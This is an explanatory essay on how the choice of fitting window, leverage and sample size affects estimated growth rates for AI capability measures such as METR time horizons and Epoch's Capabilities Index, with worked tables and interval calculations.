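# Time windows and structural breaks in AI progress trends: how to tell whether progress has accelerated

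## What a growth rate for AI progress measures

Researchers who track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) score successive models on some measure of ability, plot the scores against release dates and fit a line through them. The slope of that line is a growth rate, which people quote as the speed of AI progress. The rate depends heavily on which dates the fit includes. In January 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published three growth rates for the length of software task that the best models can complete. That length doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series, which starts in 2019, every 130.8 days for models released since 2023, and every 88.6 days for models released since 2024.

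Per year, these rates multiply the task length by about 3.6, 7 and 17. If a model can do one-hour tasks today, its successor in two years would do 13-hour tasks at the slowest rate, 48-hour tasks at the middle one and 300-hour tasks, nearly two months of full-time work, at the fastest. All three rates are fair summaries of the data behind them. They differ mainly in the start of the fitting window, which is the earliest release date that METR included in the fit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented newer METR results in November, but the January table is still useful because it shows three windows side by side.

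### Two measures of capability

The *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a person anything from a second to 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of them, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. The team then ran each model about eight times on every task, marked each run a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped function σ that turns any number into a probability:

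p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the success rate is σ(0), or one half. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and, on the same curve, about 36% of two-hour tasks.

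The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

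The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) has a different origin. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which developers test models, wear out: Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on the field, puts their useful life at one to three years before the best models score near the top. A model from 2023 and one from 2025 may therefore have no informative test in common. Epoch's answer is to estimate a capability C for every model m, together with a difficulty D and a slope α for every benchmark b, so that

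performance(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

comes as close as possible to all the recorded results at once. One edition drew on 1,123 results, from 147 models and 39 benchmarks. Overlaps hold the scale together. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GPT-4 scored 92% there and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a hard competition exam. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock exam. GPT-4 thus links two models with no result in common on these tests, and the index puts the three at about 98, 126 and 150. The units are arbitrary; the scale runs through 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 for GPT-5.

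C plays the same role in the ECI formula as log h does in the horizon formula. Each additional ECI point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, and each doubling of the horizon does the same for the odds on a given task. It therefore makes sense to fit a line to the logarithm of the horizon and to the ECI itself, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does. The slopes then give a doubling time for the horizon and points per year for the ECI. Epoch's figure for ECI growth is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure, on an internal version of the index, is 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

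In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, that implies 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. This matches METR's figure for models since 2023, but the match shouldn't carry much weight because the two figures cover different periods and use different success rates.

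### From a line to a doubling time

A straight-line fit has the form y = a + b·t, where t is the release date in years and y the score. The *slope* b is the rise in y per year. Each model has a *residual*, its actual score minus the line's value on its release date, and ordinary least squares, the method Kwa and colleagues used, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Analysts usually admit only *frontier models*, those that set a new best score on the measure when they came out. If y is the logarithm of the quantity of interest, the fit is *log-linear* and its slope is a constant growth rate. The *doubling time* follows from it:

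doubling time = ln 2 / b

A slope of 1.936 natural-log units per year gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 1.936 = 0.693 / 1.936 = 0.358 years. Multiplying by 365.25 converts this to 130.8 days, METR's value for models since 2023. The yearly growth factor is e^1.936, or 6.9. A slope in base-2 logs is already in doublings per year (2.79 in this case), so dividing ln 2 by it gives the wrong doubling time.

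"Twice as fast" is better defined as a slope twice as steep, or equivalently a doubling time half as long, because the ratio of two slopes stays the same whatever unit of time one picks. The ratio of two growth factors does not. METR's full series has a slope of 1.29 and its series since 2024 has a slope of 2.86, which is 2.2 times as steep. The yearly growth factors for these two lines, 3.6 and 17, differ almost fivefold, while the monthly factors, 1.11 and 1.27, differ by only about 14%.

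On a logarithmic scale, if every horizon were too low by a factor of ten, the correction would add 2.3 log units to each point and raise the line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single horizon partly for this reason, because tasks that happen to suit machines raise every model's horizon together. One of the paper's main authors wrote for METR nine months later that they had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that the long-run slope had always been the important number.

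Errors that vary with task length change the slope of the trend line. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the human time estimates were too short, especially for the easiest repairs, which would lower the weaker models' horizons.

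A growth rate therefore describes progress on a particular set of tasks, timed in a particular way, and may not carry over to other work. Naam argues that it doesn't. He estimates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's own research work and nine minutes in Google's, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates from the ECI would suggest. If those ratios stayed constant, they wouldn't change the doubling time, however large they were. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected from June to October 2026. The evidence for that is thin so far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, but the company warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models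 improved, so the trend may partly reflect the choice of tasks.

### Four questions behind one number

People use a figure like 88.6 days to answer at least four questions, and the evidence each one needs is different.

A fitted line is a good way to estimate the average growth rate over a period, but very different histories can produce the same average. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives GPT-4's horizon as four minutes in March 2023 and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon therefore rose 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months on average. Steady growth would produce those endpoints, but so would two slow years followed by much faster growth.

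The current rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the newest models, which are few and often the worst measured. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months before. That comparison alone would imply a doubling time of two months, but METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concluded that the apparent speed-up might be real or a statistical artefact. Even METR's doubling time of 88.6 days is an average over roughly two years, not the rate at publication.

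Testing whether the rate has changed requires two rates and the uncertainty of the comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimated that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1, the ratio that would mean no change. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year and Epoch's 14 can't be used for this test, because they come from different versions of the index and from overlapping periods. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, as reported in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research,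 which is a stricter test than twice the long-run average.

A fit to past data can't establish whether a growth rate will last, because that depends on what causes the growth. Kwa and colleagues extended their long-run line to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They added that training models to act as agents, and later the automation of AI research, could steepen the trend, while limits on computing power could flatten it. Cotra predicts in a subtitle that superintelligence will follow within a year if acceleration compounds. That forecast starts from the measured rate, but the rest of it depends on the assumption of compounding.

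These questions are easy to confuse. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the trend since 2024 as the current rate and METR's January update as confirmation of a speed-up. It says this rate suggests human-level general AI in a median of three years, but it also expects the pace to drop in 2026 or 2027. None of this is unreasonable, but the forecast depends on much more than a doubling time.

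### What counts as acceleration

In these trends, *acceleration* means growth faster than the earlier constant rate. An exponential with a constant growth rate has not accelerated in this sense, although it has in the everyday sense of gaining more this year than last. For example, a horizon that goes from one hour to two, four and eight at equal intervals gains one hour, then two, then four. It bends sharply upward on a plot in hours, but its growth rate is constant and its points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the finding that some capabilities still follow an exponential path, which indicates fast growth and, if anything, an unchanged growth rate. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls an upward curve in benchmark results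 the clearest signal of acceleration, but the curve has to appear on the ECI or on the log of the horizon, where steady progress is a straight line.

Points can leave a line in more than one way. A *structural break* is a date at which the parameters of a trend change, in slope, in level or in both. Picture a score that climbs ten points a year along the edge of a ruler. In a slope change the ruler tilts at the break date, and the line runs on from the same spot, only steeper. In a *level jump* someone lifts the ruler and sets it down higher at the old tilt, so that the score rises once and then grows as before. A smooth upward curve bends a little everywhere, and no date marks the change. With a break after year 2, the numbers might run like this:

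| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady line | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Slope change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
| Level jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 145 | 155 | 165 | 175 |
| Smooth curve | 100 | 108 | 120 | 136 | 156 | 180 | 208 |

The steady line is 100 + 10t. The slope change adds 10 points for every year after year 2, the level jump adds 15 points once, and the curve is 100 + 6t + 2t². At year 4, all three departures are well above the steady line but within five points of one another, so an analyst with noisy scores could easily confirm that the trend had changed without being able to tell how. At year 6, they are up to 33 points apart.

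Anthropic's record in 2026 is a current example. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the company's public models alone could support a case for a one-off step at Claude Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. But he argues that including the unreleased internal models rules out that interpretation and shows a faster rate. Next year's gain would be about the same as in the years before Mythos if it was a one-off step, but nearly double at METR's estimated ratio.

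## Choosing the start and end dates

Models near the edges of a fitting window affect the slope much more than those in the middle. An analyst can therefore change the estimated growth rate severalfold by moving the start or end date just enough to add or drop one model.

### How much each model counts

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the scores:

b = Σ wᵢ · yᵢ, with wᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄) / Σⱼ (tⱼ − t̄)²

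Here tᵢ is the release date of model i, yᵢ is its score, and t̄ is the average release date of the models in the fit. The weight on each score is proportional to the distance between the model's release date and t̄, and is negative for earlier models and positive for later ones. A high score therefore flattens the line if it comes early in the window and steepens it if it comes late.

The ECI scores that Epoch AI used for its September 2026 trend analysis show how much the start date can affect a slope. Epoch published slopes of 14 and 6 points a year for two groups of models. The other ECI slopes in this section are new calculations from the same table. Between March 2023 and June 2024, five models set a record, from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A line through all five rises by 2.3 points a year, but a line that leaves out GPT-4 and starts with the next model rises by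 11.5.

| Model | Release | ECI | Weight with GPT-4 | Weight without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.19 | −0.85 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.51 | 0.07 | −3.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.61 | 0.17 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.00 | 0.36 | 2.96 |

Each weight is how much the slope changes, in points per year, when that model's score rises by one point. The weights add up to zero, so subtracting 126 from every score simplifies the arithmetic without changing the result.

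GPT-4 came out almost a year before the other four models, which all appeared within 16 weeks of one another. Statisticians measure such isolation by a point's *leverage*, 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σⱼ (tⱼ − t̄)², where n is the number of models and tᵢ is the date of model i. Leverage is the amount by which the fitted line rises at a model's date when that model's score rises by one. For a straight line the leverages always add up to two, so the average among five models is 0.4, but GPT-4's is 0.96. The line therefore passes almost exactly through GPT-4, and the other four models mainly determine its slope from there. That slope, 2.3 points a year, is a weighted average of two rates. The rise from GPT-4 to the centre of the later group, at 1.8 points a year, has a weight of 95%, and growth within that group, at 11.5 points a year, has a weight of only 5%.

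An error in GPT-4's score therefore changes the slope by almost as many points a year. Epoch's 90% interval for that score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. With the other scores held fixed, the lower end would give a slope of 6.9 points a year and the upper end would give −1.0. Removing GPT-4 doesn't solve the problem, because Claude 3 Opus then becomes the earliest model and its weight goes from nearly zero to −3.0. The 2.3 figure is an average over 15 months, most of which saw hardly any gain, while the 11.5 figure scales up less than four months of progress to a full year. Neither is a good estimate of how fast AI was progressing in 2024.

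### A line across two rates

When the growth rate changes inside the window, the fitted slope may not match the rate before or after the change. For example, the slope-change series in the earlier table rises by 10 points a year until year 2 and by 20 a year after that. A least-squares line through its seven values has a slope of 17.1. The line starts seven points too low, is seven points too high at year 2 and ends four points too low. If growth continued at 20 points a year, the line's forecast for year 7 would be seven points too low. Residuals that are positive at both ends and negative in the middle are a sign that later growth was faster.

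How closely the fitted slope follows the new rate depends on when in the window the change happens. With many evenly spaced models, the slope is a weighted average of the growth rates across the window, and the weight at a fraction u of the way through is 6u(1 − u). Growth in the middle therefore counts most and growth near either end counts least, with the last quarter of the window contributing only 16%. The outermost scores still have large weights, but growth in the last month raises only the last one or two scores, while growth in the middle raises all the scores after it. As a result, the slope over a long window changes slowly after a recent acceleration.

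Because real models come out at irregular intervals, a slope fitted over a long window can hide a period of slow progress. All 18 record-setters from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, give a slope of 13.6 points a year. This is close to the 14.2 given by the 13 models since September 2024, even though the five earlier models, which span the first 15 months, give only 2.3. The long-window slope is a weighted average in which growth within the early group has a weight of only 8% and growth within the late group has a weight of a quarter. The remaining two-thirds goes to the climb from the centre of the early group to the centre of the late one, at 14.7 points a year. That climb includes a rise of 6.6 points in the 12 weeks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, which neither shorter fit contains.

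### METR's three start dates

The choice of start date matters more for METR's horizons, where it changes the doubling time by a factor of more than two.

| Start of window | Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | METR, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 207 days | 196.5 days |
| 2023 | 172 days | 130.8 days |
| 2024 | about three months | 88.6 days |

Much of the difference between the two later starts comes from a plateau in 2023. In the January results, METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. A doubling time of 88.6 days would have multiplied the horizon by more than six over those eight months. A window that opens in 2023 begins with this plateau, where scores strongly affect the fitted trend, while a window that opens in 2024 leaves it out. The ECI also shows little progress in this period, with Claude 3 Opus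 beating GPT-4 by only 0.3 points after nearly a year. The plateau was probably real, since both measures show it, but neither shows whether it was a normal part of the trend or an unusual pause.

The full series depends on three OpenAI models from before 2023: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR didn't rerun them for the January update, because that would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Instead, it combined their old estimates with the new ones. These three models strongly affect the trend because they are so far from the rest. When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, while the doubling time for the full series stayed within a day of its old value.

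These anchors exist because short windows gave different doubling times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), another version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, describes exploratory work on nine models from 2023 and 2024, all at or near the frontier, using tasks that take people at least a minute. The horizon doubled about every six months, and this still held after the team added two models from 2025. But only two of the original nine models dated from 2023, and the error bars were very wide. When the team kept only the 2024 models, the doubling time dropped to about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust.

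The team responded by extending the series backwards. Older models failed nearly every task in the existing suite, so the team wrote 66 tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. GPT-2 succeeded on 40% of these, GPT-3 on 65% and GPT-3.5 on 95%. With these models included, the doubling time for 2019–2025 was 207 days. The longer tasks and the models since 2023 alone gave 172 days, and the team judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

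The extension made the average much steadier, because the error in any one model is small compared with six years of growth. But it can't show how fast horizons were growing in 2024, which is what the short windows disagreed about. The long line also combines results from two sets of tasks. The horizons of the three old models rest almost entirely on the very short tasks, since GPT-3 solved none of the longer software tasks and GPT-3.5 solved only 1%. GPT-4 solved 98% of the short tasks, so its horizon and those of its successors depend on the longer ones. Few tasks in the suite fall between the two sets, which Kwa and colleagues say limits their ability to measure horizons in that range.

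The windows lead to very different forecasts. On the 2019–2025 trend, Kwa and colleagues put the central date for a one-month horizon in mid-2029. The 2024–2025 trend moved half of the probability into late 2026 and 2027, but they had little confidence in that trend because it covered only seven frontier models. Other choices in the analysis matter much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, including tasks that no person completed. Counting failed human attempts changed the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

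### Where the data stop

Analysts pay less attention to the end date than to the start date, perhaps because the choice seems obvious. Most stop at the newest model available, and the newest models have a large influence on the fitted trend.

A series that includes only record-setting models always ends on a record. Claude Fable 5 set the last record in Epoch's table, 162.48, in June 2026. No later model had beaten it by 1 September, when Epoch took the data. Claude Opus 5 came closest, at 161.59. The fit does not include those 12 weeks without a record. Adding the standing record as an extra point on 1 September lowers the slope since September 2024 from 14.2 to 13.6. Analysts can reasonably prefer either figure, but readers need to know how long it had been since the last record.

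Stopping before a lull has a larger effect in a short series. A fit from o1-mini in September 2024 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 gives a rate of 15.6 points a year. The record rose by only 3.2 points over the next six months, and extending the fit to GPT-5 Pro in October lowers the rate to 12.7. Extending it to June 2026 brings the rate back up to 14.2. An analyst could arrive at the highest of these figures without choosing the end date in bad faith, because analysts tend to write about progress after an impressive release, which then becomes the last point in the fit.

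Adding one model changes the slope by the model's distance above or below the old line, multiplied by its weight in the new fit. Before o3, the window had only three models and a slope of 14.48. o3 was 1.09 points above the extended line and had a weight of 1.06, so it raised the slope by 1.16, to 15.64. Fourteen months later, Claude Fable 5 entered as the thirteenth model with a weight of 0.22, so the same 1.09-point distance would have changed the slope by about a quarter of a point.

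METR's longer series are just as stable. On a chart Dror Poleg built from METR's results file, with models up to April 2026, the doubling time is about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. New models and a correction to METR's method had together changed the whole-period figure by only eight days since January, and the post-2023 figure by only two.

Access to models can also set the end date. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher estimate of 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. These internal models are legitimate evidence about Anthropic's progress, but including them would favour Anthropic in a comparison with a rival whose series stops at its latest public release, because Anthropic's window would run later.

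Measurement limits also affect the choice of end date. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable horizons above 16 hours, and that its published list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. A fit that uses every point up to the latest date may therefore give one of its largest weights to a model that the tasks can barely measure, while missing strong models released just before it. Ending the window at the last reliable measurement avoids this problem but leaves out the most recent data.

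### Start dates that don't depend on the result

A start date is most credible when the analyst could have chosen it without seeing the scores, for example because of data quality. Epoch starts its analysis with GPT-4, which it considers the first genuine frontier model in its standard dataset. Meta released LLaMA-65B 18 days earlier, and at 109.7 points it was then the best model in the table. If it counted as a record-setter, the slope up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be 9.3 points a year instead of 2.3. Leaving it out is sensible, because it held the record only because the table has no models from before 2023. Still, the figure of 2.3 depends so heavily on this choice that it can support only weak conclusions.

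A known change in how developers build models is another good reason to choose a particular start date. Epoch starts its recent trend in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch estimates that record-setting models have gained 14 points a year since then, compared with six for models without reasoning training, measured from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The start date could have been chosen from the news alone, but Epoch's April report had already found a break around the arrival of reasoning models, using much of the same data. Its September figures are useful estimates of the two rates, but the contrast between them does not independently confirm a break.

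The simplest rule is to use a fixed number of years, which prevents an analyst from picking the window that gives the preferred answer. For windows ending with Claude Fable 5, the slope for record-setting models is 15.8 ECI points a year over three years, 15.1 over two years and 15.8 over one year. The slope can still depend on the exact length of the window when a model falls close to its edge. Shortening the one-year window by two days would exclude OpenAI's o3-pro and raise the slope to 16.7.

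The earlier period in any comparison needs the same care. METR measured Anthropic's speed-up against the company's progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae reports that METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

### Plotting the slope against the start date

Instead of defending one start date, an analyst can show the result for all of them. The procedure is to fix the end date, fit a line from every possible first model onwards and plot each slope against the date on which its window starts. The four series from the earlier table, all ending in year 6, show what to look for:

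| Start of window | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady line | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slope change after year 2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Level jump after year 2 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Smooth curve | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |

If the slope of the trend changed, the plot of estimated rate against start date rises to the new rate and stays there. If there was a one-off jump, the plot falls back to the old rate once the window starts after the jump. METR's January figures cover only three start dates, with rates of 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. The rate rises at each step, but three values are too few to show whether it levels off.

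Epoch's table allows a fuller version. Every window here ends at Claude Fable 5:

| First model | Release | Models in fit | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 18 | 13.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 17 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 16 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 15 | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 14 | 15.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 13 | 14.2 |
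| o1 | December 2024 | 12 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 11 | 14.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10 | 14.6 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 9 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 7 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 6 | 17.4 |

Every start date up to June 2025 gives between 13.6 and 15.8 points a year, so a claim of roughly 15 doesn't depend on picking a particular one. The highest figure, 18.3, depends on starting the window with GPT-5 Pro, which scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5 had two months earlier. A low first score makes the line steeper. The rise over the last few rows could mean that progress sped up in late 2025, but it could also come from the lull just before, which has a larger effect when the window contains few models.

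Neighbouring slopes on such a plot share most of their data, so their similarity is not independent evidence of a trend. Slopes for later start dates also scatter more, because each is based on fewer models over a shorter time. Since all the windows include the growth of 2025 and 2026, none of the 13 slopes is close to the 2.3 points a year of the first five models. To find an early slow period, the analyst has to move the end date as well, for instance by sliding a fixed-length window along the whole series.

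## Estimating a rate from a few recent models

The last six models to set an ECI record, from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, give a slope of 17.4 points a year, while all 13 record-setters since September 2024 give 14.2. Progress could have sped up, or the difference could be luck, because a slope fitted to six models can easily miss the true rate by a few points a year.

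### How precise a short fit can be

The *standard error* of a slope measures how far the fitted value typically falls from the true one when scores scatter randomly around a straight line:

SE(b) = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The residual spread s is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2, where n is the number of models. If the models are evenly spaced over a window of T years, the formula is close to

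SE(b) ≈ s · √12 / (T · √n)

The length of the window therefore matters more than the number of models. Doubling the number of models in the same window divides the standard error by about 1.4, while doubling the length of the window with the same number of models halves it. If models come out at a steady rate, halving the window also halves the number of models, which multiplies the standard error by 2 × √2, or about 2.8.

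The 95% interval grows faster still. With plenty of data it extends about two standard errors to either side. With few data the spread s is itself uncertain, since a handful of points can lie close to a line by chance, and Student's t distribution gives a larger multiplier to allow for this. Suppose that a new record arrives every month and that s is 0.78 ECI points:

| Models in fit | Standard error (points a year) | Multiplier | 95% margin |
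|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.28 | 2.07 | ±0.6 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 2.23 | ±1.7 |
| 6 | 2.24 | 2.78 | ±6.2 |
| 3 | 6.62 | 12.71 | ±84 |

Three models say almost nothing about the rate, however neatly they line up.

### The last six records

Epoch AI published the scores and dates below. The residuals, and the other calculations from these scores, are new.

| Model | Release | ECI | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
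| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | −0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 0.95 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | −0.52 |

The squared residuals add up to 2.44, so s is √(2.44 / 4), or 0.78. With time in years, the squared distances of the release dates from their average add up to 0.225, which has a square root of 0.474. The standard error is 0.78 / 0.474 = 1.65 points a year. Multiplying by 2.78 gives a margin of 4.6 and a 95% interval from 12.8 to 21.9.

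That interval includes both the longer fit's rate of 14.2 and a rate 50% higher. This comparison is informal, because the six records are also among the 13, and a proper test has to account for the uncertainty in both periods. The same calculation for the 13 records gives an interval of 12.8 to 15.6. The short window's interval has the same lower end but extends to higher rates.

Even this interval may be too narrow. The 13 records scatter around their trend line by 1.16 points, about 50% more than the six recent models scatter around theirs. If 1.16 is closer to the true scatter, the interval for the recent rate runs from 12.0 to 22.7.

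A high R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, is no reassurance. It's 0.965 for the six records, but that mostly reflects how much the scores rose. For a straight-line fit, R² and the standard error are linked by

SE(b) / b = √((1 − R²) / (R² · (n − 2)))

With six models, an R² of 0.965 means the slope has a standard error of 9.5% and a margin of error of about a quarter of its value. The same R² with three models would give a margin of more than twice the slope, so the data would be compatible with no growth. The 13-record fit has an R² of 0.979, only slightly higher, but its margin is 1.4 points a year instead of 4.6. The six-model R² is high enough to show growth, but not to exclude a rate of 14.2 points a year. With the same slope of 17.4, that would require an R² above 0.983.

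### Errors that models share

The calculation so far assumes that each model's error is independent of the others, which is doubtful. Epoch's 90% intervals for the six scores imply errors with standard deviations of roughly 1.1 to 2.0 points, but the scores scatter around the line by only 0.78 points. Independent errors of that size would produce scatter this small about one time in 13. More likely, the errors move together because the models are scored on many of the same benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to complete the same METR tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models.

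A shared error distorts the slope only if it grows or shrinks along the scale. Suppose that Epoch's method overstated each model's distance above 153 points by a tenth. The true slope would then be 15.8 instead of 17.4, but the residuals wouldn't reveal the error, because the six scores would fit a line as well as correct scores would, with the same R².

Time horizons carry a risk of this sort because the newest models' horizons depend on the longest tasks. In its January update, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts 80% of such estimates within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates in a noisy set tend to be too long, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. One correction for this lowered frontier horizons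 by about 30%, but the analysis couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. METR's published intervals don't include this noise. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) warns that a systematic error in the long tasks could lead people to misjudge the acceleration of 2025.

A few tasks can also greatly change one model's estimated horizon. When METR dropped its publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to a little over seven, mainly because the model had done so well on five public research-engineering tasks. METR regarded those scores as legitimate. But in a one-year fit to six evenly spaced models, a 40% cut in the last horizon would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to 102.

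Neighbouring models can also share an error. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty. They found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. The new curve substantially changed the estimates for six systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, putting some outside METR's 95% intervals. Most of these systems are from the GPT-4 era, so an error in their estimates would tilt any trend line that starts in 2023.

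### Records are not a random sample

Four of the last six record-setters are OpenAI models, released within five months of one another. If GPT-5.2 Pro was above the trend, its successors probably were too, because developers build on their previous models. Six related models therefore contain less information than six unrelated ones. If neighbouring deviations from the trend had a correlation of 0.5, the usual interval would need to be about 1.6 times as wide. This is partly because the fitted slope would vary more from one possible history to another, and partly because a run of similar deviations looks like part of the trend, which makes the residuals too small. The six residuals in the table mostly alternate in sign, so they show no sign of such runs, but six are too few to rule out a correlation.

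A record-only series also favors models with positive measurement error over those with negative error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 in July 2026 and missed the record by 1.4 points, less than the uncertainty in either score. This selection doesn't change the slope if it inflates the first and last records equally, but it makes the slope too steep if more models compete for each record later on, because the top score in a larger field tends to have a larger positive error. The series also looks smoother than progress really was, because a record can never be lower than the one before it.

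Analysts could include every strong release instead of only the record-setting models, but they would then be estimating the progress of a broader group. The models would also still share benchmarks and developers.

### What different intervals cover

Published intervals for growth rates are calculated in quite different ways. Many come from a *bootstrap*, which repeats the analysis thousands of times, each time on data redrawn at random with replacement, and reports the range of the results.

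Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in METR's 207-day doubling time by drawing 10,000 bootstrap samples in three stages: families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual attempts. The 95% interval ran from 166 to 240 days. This grouping matters because repeated attempts at a task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

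METR resamples the tasks separately for each model when it computes the interval on a single model's horizon. An interval for a slope should instead use the same sample of tasks for every model in each draw. A sample with many easy tasks then raises every horizon, and most of the effect cancels out. This is why METR says in its January note that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate error bars suggest.

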